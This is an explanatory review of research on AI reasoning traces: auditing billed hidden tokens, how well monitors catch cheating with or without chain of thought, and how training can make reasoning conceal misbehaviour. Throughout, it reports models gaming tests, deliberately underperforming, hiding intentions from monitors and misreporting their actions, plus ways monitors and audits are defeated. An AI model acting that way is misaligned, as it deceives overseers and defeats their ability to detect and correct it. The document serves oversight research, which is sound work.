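Visible reasoning can also help users notice when a model is stuck. *Know When to Stop* (2026) examined 960 traces from a small model working on competition mathematics and found repeated calculations and self-contradictions, which it treats as signs of unproductive reasoning. A user who saw the same calculation a third time could stop the model and rephrase the question. If the reasoning is hidden, the user sees only a long wait and can't tell whether the model is making progress.

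Developers can limit the number of tokens a model uses without reading them, but a fixed limit cuts off productive searches as well as loops. Users who can read the reasoning may also stop a model too early. According to *ARBOR*, models return to an abandoned branch roughly 20% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, so a search that looks lost may still recover.

### Paying for text one can't read

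Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge customers for all of a model's reasoning, including the failed attempts, even when the API returns only a short summary or nothing, so the number of tokens on the bill doesn't match the text the customer receives.

When customers pay for hidden reasoning tokens, even an accurate count doesn't show them whether the model needed all that reasoning or repeated the same answer eight times. They also can't check the count. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that a provider could add hidden tokens to increase the bill without necessarily improving the answer, a practice it calls token inflation.

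Researchers have proposed ways to audit the number of reasoning tokens billed to customers without showing them the reasoning. In *CoIn* (2025), the provider divides the reasoning into blocks and commits to a digital fingerprint of each, so it can't change them later. An outside auditor counts the blocks and checks whether a sample of them is relevant to the answer. The method detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts in tests. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) instead estimates how much reasoning a question and answer should have required, so an auditor can look for bills that differ too much from it.

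Hoque, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Token Inflation* (2026) that a dishonest provider could defeat both methods. Against CoIn, the provider could submit copies of its real reasoning, which are just as relevant to the answer as the original. This inflated the token count by 1,469% on average without detection, enough to turn a $100 charge for reasoning into about $1,569. Rejecting identical blocks helped, but the provider could still inflate the count by 687% by adding a few tokens to each copy.

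The provider could inflate the prediction method's estimate by changing the answer or the data used to train the auditor's model. Adding the word "boxed" to the end of an answer raised the estimate by 82 tokens on average. With control over the training data, the provider could raise it by 247%. These experiments are not evidence that any company overcharges its customers.

Showing customers the full reasoning would make large-scale padding easier to notice, but it wouldn't guarantee an accurate bill. A provider can divide the same text into tokens in more than one way, and Hoque and colleagues found that this alone let a provider overstate the count by about 51% without failing a statistical audit. They conclude that a reliable audit needs evidence outside the provider's control, such as a record from secure hardware, a cryptographic proof of the computation or a rerun by a third party.

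## What can an overseer detect with the full reasoning that a summary or an answer would miss?

A model's full reasoning can show why it took an action and which plans it considered and dropped. This helps an overseer catch cheating that looks like ordinary work, deliberate mistakes that look like honest ones, and correct answers that rest on bad reasoning. In one OpenAI experiment, a monitor caught 95% of certain cheats when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it couldn't. Researchers have barely tested how much of that advantage remains when the monitor reads a summary instead.

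### How a monitor works

An automated monitor is usually a language model with written instructions on what misbehaviour to look for. Its verdict may include how urgent the problem is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, describes a monitoring system that can page staff who are able to stop the work.

Monitors can miss real misbehaviour, which lowers their recall (the share of real misbehaviour they flag), or raise false alarms, which lowers their precision (the share of their flags that are right).

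Detection depends on what the monitor can read. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent (a model that works through a task using tools) that had to repair some code. The table shows what different monitors would see if the agent carried out the plan it wrote in its reasoning. The summary in the table is invented.

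| The monitor reads | What it would see |
|---|---|
| Actions and answer | The agent made a function called "verify" always return "true", and the tests pass. |
| A summary | "I updated the verification function and confirmed that the tests pass." |
| Raw chain of thought | The agent expects a genuine solution to be hard, notes that the tests check only a certain function, and considers making "verify" always return "true". |
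| Everything | The plan and the change that carried it out. |

Someone who sees only the code might think the change is a placeholder the agent forgot to finish. The raw reasoning makes that unlikely, because it includes the genuine solution the agent considered first. But the reasoning alone doesn't show whether the agent carried out the plan.

### Catching cheats in coding tasks

Baker and colleagues tested monitors on OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, while it was still in training. The model had to add features to programs and make them pass automated tests. It found two cheats that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the system skip tests.

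The researchers gave the same instructions to two monitors, both running GPT-4o, a weaker model than the agent they were checking. One monitor received only the agent's actions and final output, while the other also received its chain of thought. Both cheats left recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could find them with a text search and check the monitors' verdicts.

| | Actions and output only | With the reasoning |
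|---|---|---|
| Recall, ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
| Recall, skipping tests | 80% | 97% |
| Recall, both cheats | 60% | 95% |
| Precision, both cheats | 81% | 77% |

Out of 1,000 cheating runs, the monitor without the reasoning would catch 600 and the monitor with it would catch 950, reducing the number missed from 400 to 50. The average gain of 350 varied by type of cheat. It was 530 per 1,000 runs for ending the program early and 170 per 1,000 for skipping tests.

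The second monitor would also raise more flags that the text search didn't confirm, about 280 compared with 140. Some of these were probably real cheats, because the monitors were checking for any misbehaviour and the search covered only two kinds. The second monitor's lower precision is therefore weak evidence that reading the reasoning causes more false alarms.

Once people knew about both cheats, a text search could have caught them. Monitors are more useful for cheats that nobody has anticipated. Baker and colleagues report that their monitor also caught rarer cheats, such as placeholder code that passed because the tests were weak. When they checked by hand, they found few cheats that the monitor had missed, but they didn't search systematically, so its recall on unfamiliar cheats is unknown.

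The monitor's task was also easier because the model was open about its intentions. In a later experiment, the researchers found that penalising suspicious reasoning during training could teach a model to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

### How well do monitors read newer models?

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with evaluations from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues. In each one, Astra performs a task, and a monitor answers a question about what it did. Some evaluations add something to the task, such as a hint, and the monitor judges whether the addition influenced Astra's answer. In others, the monitor identifies which steps Astra took on a problem with few possible solutions, or judges whether the result has a certain property, such as containing code that cheats.

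The score is the share of positive cases the monitor identifies multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that identifies 90% of the positives and clears 80% of the negatives scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears none of the negatives.

OpenAI reports that Astra's results follow the main pattern in the 2025 paper. Monitors do better when the model writes a longer chain of thought, and monitors that can read the chain of thought do substantially better than those that see only actions.

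Astra's chain of thought was less useful to monitors than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter reasoning, which omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs and is sometimes nearly empty. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. On one set of health questions, researchers influenced Astra's answers, and its reasoning often gave a reason that looked independent of that influence. However, its final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did.

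The LessWrong essay *astra is hard to monitor* disputes OpenAI's explanation, arguing that the decline is concentrated in tests where the reasoning could be held against the model, such as those involving destructive actions. OpenAI's results partly support both views. When the researchers compared chains of thought of similar length, the gap largely disappeared on a sabotage test but remained on the destructive-actions test. Length probably explains much of the decline, but not all of it.

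Some misbehaviour leaves almost no evidence outside the reasoning. OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose on a multiple-choice test about dangerous subjects, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The answers alone can't show that the errors were deliberate, because a wrong choice made on purpose looks the same as a mistake.

One monitor read only the chain of thought and looked specifically for deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of Sol's cases but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI's general misbehaviour monitor could read everything, yet it caught almost none from either model. A monitor's instructions may therefore matter as much as the material it can read.

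For other misbehaviour, the actions are better evidence. When OpenAI instructed the models to secretly sabotage its code, monitors given the actions did much better than one given only the chain of thought. A specialised monitor given both missed almost nothing.

The other leading companies also publish comparisons. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic tests monitors with and without the reasoning, and Google compares monitors that see the actions, the chain of thought or both. The companies' tasks and scoring differ too much for the results to show whose models are easiest to monitor.

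All three companies report signs that monitoring is getting harder. Google describes Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning remains readable and informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at controlling what its reasoning contains, and treats this as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor".

### When the answer looks right

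A final answer may leave out something important that the reasoning mentions. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested models on questions that came with hints. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its chains of thought but in none of its answers. Two other models each acknowledged it in 97.8% of their chains of thought, but in only 3.0% and 5.3% of their answers. These three were the most extreme cases. An answer can leave out a hint simply because it is short, but an overseer who read only these models' answers would almost never learn that they had noticed one.

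Checking only whether the answer is correct has a similar weakness. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to difficult physics questions from three leading models. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained an error that checking the answer alone would miss.

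These were ordinary mistakes, and most errors in the study didn't determine the answer. But a program that passes a test by cheating gives an overseer the same problem, because the result looks acceptable even though the process that produced it isn't.

A monitor given the full solution may still not check the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight monitors each solution, with or without the verified correct answer. Having the correct answer raised recall by about 30 percentage points when the solution's answer was wrong, but didn't improve it when the solution's answer was right and the error was in the reasoning. The monitors seemed to be comparing answers more than checking the steps, although the lack of improvement was measured on only 24 solutions.

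In one test, researchers showed seven monitors solutions with wrong answers and told them the answers were correct. The monitors saw the same reasoning in every condition, but they flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they were given no answer.

Failed attempts make the reasoning harder to check. Yeadon and colleagues didn't count an abandoned approach as an error unless it included a false claim. They adopted this rule after the treatment of such exploration caused the most disagreement in a pilot study.

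In one coding test of Sol, OpenAI's monitor flagged some runs as cheating because the reasoning contained cheats that the model had tried and then undone. OpenAI counted these flags as mistakes, since the final code contained no cheats. An overseer who wants to know whether a model is inclined to cheat might still find the flags useful, because the final code wouldn't show those attempts.

### What a summary is likely to leave out

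Almost nobody has measured what a monitor misses when it reads a summary instead of the raw reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues cite one comparison, by Algaba and colleagues (2026), which tested how well readers could predict whether an answer was correct. The benefit of summaries and full traces depended heavily on how capable the reader was and whether it could see the question. Detecting misbehaviour is a different task from predicting correctness, so how much summarising weakens oversight remains largely unknown. In the coding experiment, a monitor with summaries might have done nearly as well as the one with the reasoning, or no better than the one without it.

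A summary is likely to omit abandoned plans, since they seldom count as key ideas. Suppose an agent considers deleting a log of its errors, decides against it and fixes the errors instead. The summary might mention only the fix, but an overseer would want to know that the agent had considered deleting the log.

A summary can also easily omit a brief aside. The only sentence that reveals an intention to cheat might take up 15 tokens of a 3,000-token chain of thought, or half a percent. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the displayed summaries. One summary covered only the closing remarks about how to format the answer.

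A summary may also omit a change of mind by giving only the final view. An agent might first conclude that it has no permission to open a file, then argue itself out of that conclusion. The summary "The agent determined that access was appropriate" would be accurate about the outcome but leave out the earlier objection.

Even when a summary includes the relevant step, it may describe it more mildly. OpenAI noticed similarly mild wording in Astra's reasoning, which often described a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol's reasoning referred more openly to bypassing a restriction. This was one reason monitors did worse with Astra on that test. A summariser that changed "bypass the check" to "simplify the check" could also make monitors do worse.

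If developers instructed a summariser to keep anything suspicious, it would be doing part of the monitor's job, and the overseer would need the original text to notice what the summariser had missed.

Sometimes there is no summary at all. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. The institute had planned to use such summaries for monitoring during its evaluations, and warned that the gaps could undermine the monitoring.

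### When the raw text is hard to read

Summaries can still help human reviewers, who may struggle with the full reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) propose measuring a chain of thought's legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). They used a language model to rate several leading models, which scored well on both.

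The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra's reasoning is more compressed than that of OpenAI's earlier models and more often includes phrases with no clear meaning. It is still generally understandable, though preliminary evidence suggests that it may become less so later in long tasks. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI published plain-language interpretations alongside the reasoning of a group of misbehaving agents.

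Monitors may have trouble too, because they are often weaker than the models they check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* gave weak models unfinished traces from 12 stronger ones and had them complete the tasks. Across 84,000 traces, those from the highest-performing and most efficient models were the least helpful. A monitor that can't follow the reasoning is less likely to notice what is wrong with it, though this result doesn't show that monitors would miss misbehaviour in those traces.

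Shortening a reasoning trace is only one way to make it easier for people to follow. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), participants found orderly traces written by a program easier to follow than summaries of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. *ReTrace* (2025) tested an interactive display that organises a trace into phases. Participants described the model's strategy better with the display than with the raw text, scoring a median of 1.5 rather than 1.0 on a three-point scale. They also estimated more accurately how much of its reasoning the model had spent checking its work. If such a display links to the full text, a reviewer can get an overview and still read the failed attempts.

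### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

Reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching bad answers. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) studied motivated reasoning, in which a model builds a case for a conclusion it already favours. In some cases, a small monitor correctly flagged an answer for breaking a set of written rules when it saw only the rules and the answer, but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. Such cases became more common during training on every task in the study.

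The small monitor in this study accepted the reasoning, so it would be unlikely to pass difficult cases to a larger monitor, as a developer hoping to save money might want it to.

A second monitor without access to the reasoning could catch some of these cases, but it would require extra computation and produce more false alarms. How much it would add depends on the task. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, the monitor given only the actions caught hardly any cheats missed by the monitor with access to the reasoning.

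### Why faithful reasoning and monitorable reasoning are different

A chain of thought can help a monitor without being faithful. Suppose a model decides to cheat for reasons it never writes down, then writes a false excuse followed by "I'll make the check always return true". The excuse misrepresents the model's reasons, but a monitor can still catch the cheat. Conversely, a model could record its reasoning accurately but in language too compressed for any monitor to understand.

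Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness and monitorability in different ways. They can test faithfulness by adding a hint that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it, or by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. They test monitorability by comparing a monitor's verdicts with what the model is known to have done.

In a study of security flaws, Li and colleagues found that graders can miss errors in written reasoning even when there is some evidence that such reasoning reflects what a model computes. They altered the activations of DeepSeek-14B along a direction associated with identifying a flaw. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random changes, which is modest evidence that the written step reflected something the model was computing. Yet the OpenAI models used as graders recognised only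 4 of 34 incorrect analyses by three models. Two people agreed with each other much more than the graders agreed with either of them, so the problem lay at least partly with the graders.

In a second study, Li and colleagues gave models factual questions with a hint that appeared to come from an authority. In a small set of cases, a monitor correctly identified which answers the hint had changed. But seven analyses of the activations failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so the researchers couldn't confirm that the reasoning was faithful. A rule using only the final answers did just as well as the monitor, so the monitor's success didn't show that the reasoning was useful either.

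Korbak and colleagues also point out that existing faithfulness tests don't distinguish between a model that needs to write its reasoning down and one that merely tends to. A model that doesn't need the text could stop writing it and still do the task. But even text that a model needs can be unreliable. Puduppully and colleagues note that a model may depend on a trace that contains the wrong derivation. A monitor would then read the text the model used and still see a faulty account of how to reach the answer.

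## Can training on the displayed text change the hidden reasoning?

Training on the displayed text can change the hidden reasoning, at least in small models. In several experiments, penalising what a model wrote for its users also changed its chain of thought, which the penalty didn't cover. Hiding the reasoning from customers doesn't protect it from a developer's own training, although OpenAI argued in 2024 that hiding it would let the company leave it free of such pressure.

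Training can change the hidden reasoning in two ways. The grader (the program or model that scores each attempt) may base its score partly on the reasoning. Even if the grader scores only the output, training may still change the reasoning because the same network writes both.

### Penalising suspicious reasoning

Baker and colleagues tested what happens when a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning. They trained an agent, less capable than OpenAI's best model at the time, to repair code until it passed a set of tests. They told the agent not to change the tests, although it was able to. A solution counted as cheating if it passed the tests as the agent had left them but failed the originals.

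Without a penalty, the agent cheated more as training went on and wrote openly about it in its chain of thought. By halfway through, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost every case. The researchers then trained another agent that was rewarded only if it passed the tests and the monitor flagged nothing.

This agent cheated less and wrote more genuine solutions. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. In one example, the agent considered several possible fixes in its reasoning and listed functions to check. It then edited a test so that it would always pass.

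The researchers also tried using the monitor as a filter instead of a penalty. They gave the original agent up to 32 attempts at each problem and took the first solution the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalised agent did better than the filtered one, since it solved more problems honestly and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, the penalised agent's cheating began to rise quickly, while the filtered agent's stayed low. Later, the filtered agent often failed to produce any solution the monitor would accept, but a developer would at least notice that failure.

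A developer who wants to use the penalty and stop training before the cheating increases needs a way to detect cheating without relying on the reasoning. Baker and colleagues had one only because they had built the tasks around a known cheat.

Editing a test is also very simple. A comment on Daniel Kokotajlo's post *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* relays the objection that a model could do this without any written reasoning, so the text may never have mattered. Baker and colleagues partly agree. They note that such a simple cheat escaped detection only because the monitor couldn't see the agent's actions, and that complex cheats may be harder to carry out without writing them down. Still, the original agent's reasoning was an excellent guide to whether it would cheat, and the penalty made the reasoning useless for that purpose.

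### An accidental penalty at Google

Google has reported a similar effect in one of its training runs. According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the company accidentally applied a penalty for shortcut-taking to a model's written reasoning. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small existing run that was "not part of any production model" (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026; quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

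During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% fall may overstate how many shortcuts the model stopped mentioning, because it measures words. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, it would have taken 126 at the end and mentioned about 80. The number of mentioned shortcuts would have fallen by only a tenth, while the number of unmentioned ones would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

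Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This makes it likely that the penalty caused the change, although one small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

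In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some graders had been able to read the chains of thought of models in training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found this after building a system to scan its training runs for such cases. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, read an early draft of OpenAI's account and gave its assessment of the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

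OpenAI found no sign of serious damage. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, and reading the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores it gave. The model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. That score is based on the same 2025 work that OpenAI later used to test GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on its monitorability score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

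These results are compatible with Google's because Google's penalty applied to the reasoning, whereas OpenAI's grader had access to the reasoning but apparently gave it little weight. The outcome depends on how much the reasoning affects the score, which access alone doesn't determine.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused. But it described a narrower kind of damage that OpenAI's tests could have missed. Suppose a model mentioned a wish to gain power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or 15 in every million attempts overall, and the grader marked down only those. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently through an arithmetic error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, which would leave its monitorability score unchanged.

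The review puts the chance that the accident suppressed this kind of admission at about 3%. If it did, a monitor could probably still catch the model planning something harmful, because the model's reasoning about particular actions would be intact, but the company would have lost an early warning that the model had a dangerous goal.

The size of commercial training runs makes such effects hard to rule out. OpenAI's comparison of graders wasn't sensitive enough to detect a change in 1% of the scores. If the run contained ten trillion tokens, as Redwood Research guesses, a change of that size could have affected 1.5 billion of them. OpenAI did run experiments that deliberately graded the reasoning, nearly all of them on more samples than the accident had affected. The properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, didn't change much, but rare admissions might respond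 differently.

Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error affecting Claude Mythos, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. An earlier error affected far fewer attempts near the end of Opus 4.6's training. The exposed share is larger than OpenAI's, but it doesn't measure how much the rewards depended on the reasoning.

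### When the grader reads only the output

Suppose a developer fixes all such errors, so that no grader ever sees the reasoning. A penalty on the output can still change it. A model receives a question q, writes its reasoning c, and then writes an output o. It earns a reward T for completing the task and loses a penalty P if the output contains something unwanted. A simple form of reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction

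(T − P) × [∇ log p(c | q) + ∇ log p(o | q, c)],

where ∇ log p stands for the change in the weights that would make a text more likely. The grader bases P on the output alone, but P multiplies the term for the reasoning as well.

If reasoning that mentions a cheat tends to lead to an output that mentions it, penalizing such outputs will also make that reasoning less likely. Researchers call this conditional spillover. Parametric spillover happens because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns not to mention a cheat in its output may also stop mentioning it in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that training outputs to follow a company's policies could affect the reasoning in this way.

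*Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, a 2025 research note, tested whether training on the displayed text changes the hidden reasoning in Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters. In one task, the model read which objects set off a detector and had to work out whether a new object would. The researchers penalised the word "detector" in the final output. In some runs the word also disappeared from the chain of thought, where it was harmless and useful.

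In another task, the model had access to a computer containing a program that checked its answers. The researchers made the problem impossible to solve honestly, so the model could succeed only by reading the correct answer in the program or changing the program. When they penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the phrase almost disappeared from the reasoning too. The model still read the answer and succeeded as often as before.

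A model can drop a phrase and still express the idea, so the researchers also used a language model as a judge. The judge read only the model's short explanations of its commands, not the commands or the reasoning, and penalised any mention of reading the checking program. The model then mentioned this less in both its explanations and its reasoning. In most attempts it claimed it couldn't read the program, even though it read the program in the same turn. The penalty lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points, although one run with four times as much training recovered part of the loss.

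This effect can extend to tasks the model wasn't trained on. In *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen*, researchers trained two small Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions that included leaked information, such as a grader's scores. They told the models to ignore the leak but rewarded them for using it. They then penalised any admission of this, either in the chain of thought or in a summary the model later wrote for the user.

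Penalising only the summary was enough to make the chain of thought misleading. On new tasks, the models used the leaked information more and mentioned it less. One test involved dangerous medical beliefs, a subject the training had not covered. When a user believed essential oils were the right treatment for a burn, the model feigned uncertainty about basic first aid in its reasoning before agreeing. Other chains of thought rambled about the wording of the question, or looked normal but never mentioned the leak.

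The published graphs show the clearest examples from four runs, so the typical effect may be weaker. The models could also pick a leaked answer without writing anything down. The researchers cite Emmons and colleagues, who observed that models hide misbehaviour less often when they must reason in writing to carry it out.

None of these experiments penalised backtracking. If a company rewards tidy, confident answers, the same two mechanisms could remove failed attempts from the raw reasoning. But a model that needs to write out its attempts would solve fewer problems without them, so the reward for correct answers would tend to keep them in. The remarks most likely to disappear are probably those that do little to help the model find the answer, such as an admission that it is guessing.

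### Does a separate summariser solve the problem?

In the experiment with summaries, one network wrote both the reasoning and the summary. A company that uses a separate summariser, as Anthropic does, could train the summariser to be polite or discreet without changing the main model's weights. Baker and colleagues recommend such summaries because they let a company show users acceptable text without applying training pressure to the raw reasoning.

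This protects the reasoning only from pressure on the summary. The main model still writes the answer, and companies train it to give helpful and safe answers, so that training could still change the reasoning. The summary can also affect the reasoning if customers choose between two responses and the company trains the main model on their choices. Customers may prefer a response partly because its summary looks competent, and training would then favour reasoning that produces competent-looking summaries. Baker and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it.

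Supervised fine-tuning is another source of pressure. In its review, Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model could inherit reasoning that an earlier accident had distorted. A commenter on the review adds that even undistorted examples might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice. If so, training on refined trajectories, such as DeepSeek's rewritten examples, would put pressure on the reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. Redwood concludes that spillover and inheritance may each matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, and that critics shouldn't focus too much on the accidents.

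### Models that cheat silently without a penalty

Some models cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, even when they aren't penalised for mentioning it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open-weight models with rewards that contradicted their instructions, and trained control models on the same tasks with rewards that matched the instructions. The rewards depended only on the output, and none penalised openness.

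The table averages the results for the three models. The monitor read the instructions and the chain of thought but not the output. Its score combines how well it caught cheating with how well it avoided false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

| Instruction | What the faulty reward favoured | Attempts that cheated | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.21 |
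| Rate two responses that people liked equally | Preferring the one from Gemini to the one from Claude | 98% | 0.02 |
| Write code that passes every test | Passing some tests and failing others | 62% | 0.16 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the cheating attempts. In the word-limit task, models reasoned about how to stay within the limit and then wrote up to three times that many words. Yan and Hewitt suggest that models mainly reason about what is in the prompt, while training teaches them to earn the reward whether or not they discuss it.

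This seems to conflict with the results of Baker and colleagues, whose agent wrote openly about cheating until they penalised it for doing so. The tasks may explain the difference. An agent that edits test files has to find them and plan the change, whereas a model can write too many words or favour one company's responses without planning. These cheats are also easy to detect in the output, for example by counting the words. The experiment therefore shows that an unpenalised chain of thought can be uninformative, but provides less evidence about misbehaviour that takes several steps.

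Yan and Hewitt propose telling the model what its reward encourages. They collect attempts that earned different rewards and have a language model guess what the reward encourages. They keep the guess that most helps an untrained model earn the reward, and add it to the prompt during training. This raised monitoring scores by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. In the coding task, one model now wrote in its reasoning that it needed to "produce buggy solution". The developer doesn't need to know about the fault in the reward in advance. But a developer with an accurate description of the fault could also use it to correct the reward, which would be better than training a model to cheat openly.

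### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

Another approach is to change how a model learns from a reward without changing the reward itself. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, start from the idea that information in a prompt should affect the answer by way of the chain of thought. If the answer draws on the prompt directly, the reasoning may omit whatever decided it. They tested four changes to the training update:

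- Update Mask stops the answer's tokens from drawing directly on the prompt while the program calculates the update.
- Gradient Mask leaves that calculation alone but stops training from strengthening the direct connections.
- CoT Gradient lets only the computation at the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the weights.
- FACT disturbs the network's internal representation of the prompt and trains the model to cope, so that it relies less on the prompt's details.

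They tested these methods on Gemma 3 models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights. Each problem contained faulty code and a set of visible tests, and the reward depended only on passing those tests. A model could earn it by fixing the code or by writing a lookup table that listed only the expected answers to the visible tests. With every method, models soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but the smaller model passed only about 32% of the hidden ones.

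After ordinary training, the models often wrote lookup tables while their reasoning described routine debugging. They almost never revealed this in their reasoning, although nothing had penalised them for doing so. Gradient Mask did not improve this. Update Mask, FACT and CoT Gradient made the lookup table appear in the reasoning much more often, CoT Gradient most consistently, but none of them stopped the cheating.

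The gain for a monitor may be smaller than this suggests. The main measure counted a trick as revealed if the reasoning contained the code for a lookup table. In the published examples, the table also appears in the answer, so a monitor that could read the answer would have found it anyway. The reasoning around the table still describes a "corrected version" of the program. A language model judge gave similar results, but it too counted building a table as revealing the trick.

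A test on mathematics problems is more encouraging because the answer alone wouldn't show what had influenced it. Jia and colleagues trained a seven-billion-weight model on ordinary problems, then inserted wrong hints into new ones. With ordinary training, the model became less and less likely to mention a hint it followed. With CoT Gradient, its reasoning mentioned the hint in about 90% of such cases and its accuracy on problems without hints was unchanged, but it still followed wrong hints about as often.

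These methods don't address spillover directly, and the researchers didn't test them with a penalty on the output. CoT Gradient could conceivably make spillover worse, because it directs everything the model learns from the reward, including any penalty, through the reasoning tokens. The two masks also need much more memory for long texts, and the researchers couldn't use them in the mathematics test.

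A developer could instead reward reasoning for being informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, dispute the view that pressure on a chain of thought inevitably makes it harder to monitor. They propose a reward based on how much the reasoning reveals about the output, which they divide as follows:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

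X is the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y a property of the output, such as whether it cheats. Each I measures how much one variable reveals about another to someone who already knows the variables after the vertical bar. A developer can reward the left-hand side without deciding which kinds of misbehaviour to look for. But a monitor depends on the first term on the right, which can fall even as the left-hand side rises. The researchers rule this out only by assuming that training adds relevant information to the reasoning and never removes any, but models did remove it in the experiments with penalties.

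### One model to reason and another to write

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed using separate models for the reasoning and the displayed text. He called the reasoning model the Shoggoth, after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and the writing model the Face. Later discussions call the Shoggoth the Mind. The Mind works on the problem in a chain of thought, which the Face reads before writing the answer, so the company can train the Face to be polite, cautious and discreet.

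Separate weights prevent parametric spillover because updates to the Face's weights don't change the Mind's. But if both models receive the same reward, conditional spillover can still occur, because the Mind loses reward when its reasoning leads the Face to write something unwanted. To prevent this, the penalty has to apply only to the Face. A developer could also use one model and apply the penalty only to its output tokens, but parametric spillover could still occur because the weights would be shared. The table shows which kind of spillover each arrangement leaves open.

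| Arrangement | Conditional spillover | Parametric spillover |
|---|---|---|
| One model, penalty on everything it wrote | Yes | Yes |
| One model, penalty on output tokens only | No | Yes |
| Two models, both penalised | Yes | No |
| Two models, only the Face penalised | No | No |

*Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* tests a simplified version by training two models together on the detector task. The word "detector" sometimes survived in the Mind's reasoning, but the results varied widely between runs. The researchers count this as some evidence for the idea, but it is weak because the test involved one harmless word and a small model. A comment on the note suggests an easier change, giving the reasoning and the output separate vocabularies. That might reduce spillover, but most of the network would still be shared.

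The main cost is training and running a second model, the Face, that can turn long reasoning into a good answer. Companies that pay for a separate summariser already bear part of this cost. But a summariser small enough to be cheap might write worse answers or misunderstand difficult reasoning, so the Face would need to be more capable and therefore more expensive.

Agents raise a further problem because they output actions as well as text. If the Mind chooses which commands to run, any penalty for suspicious commands will affect the Mind directly. If the Face chooses them, it has to do some reasoning of its own, so the developer must monitor a second model.

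The arrangement would also make the displayed text less useful as evidence of the model's reasoning. A company would train the Face to please readers and follow company policies, and the Face would not have to report the attempts that the Mind abandoned. Monitors with access to the Mind's reasoning would benefit, but customers would see only what the Face wrote.

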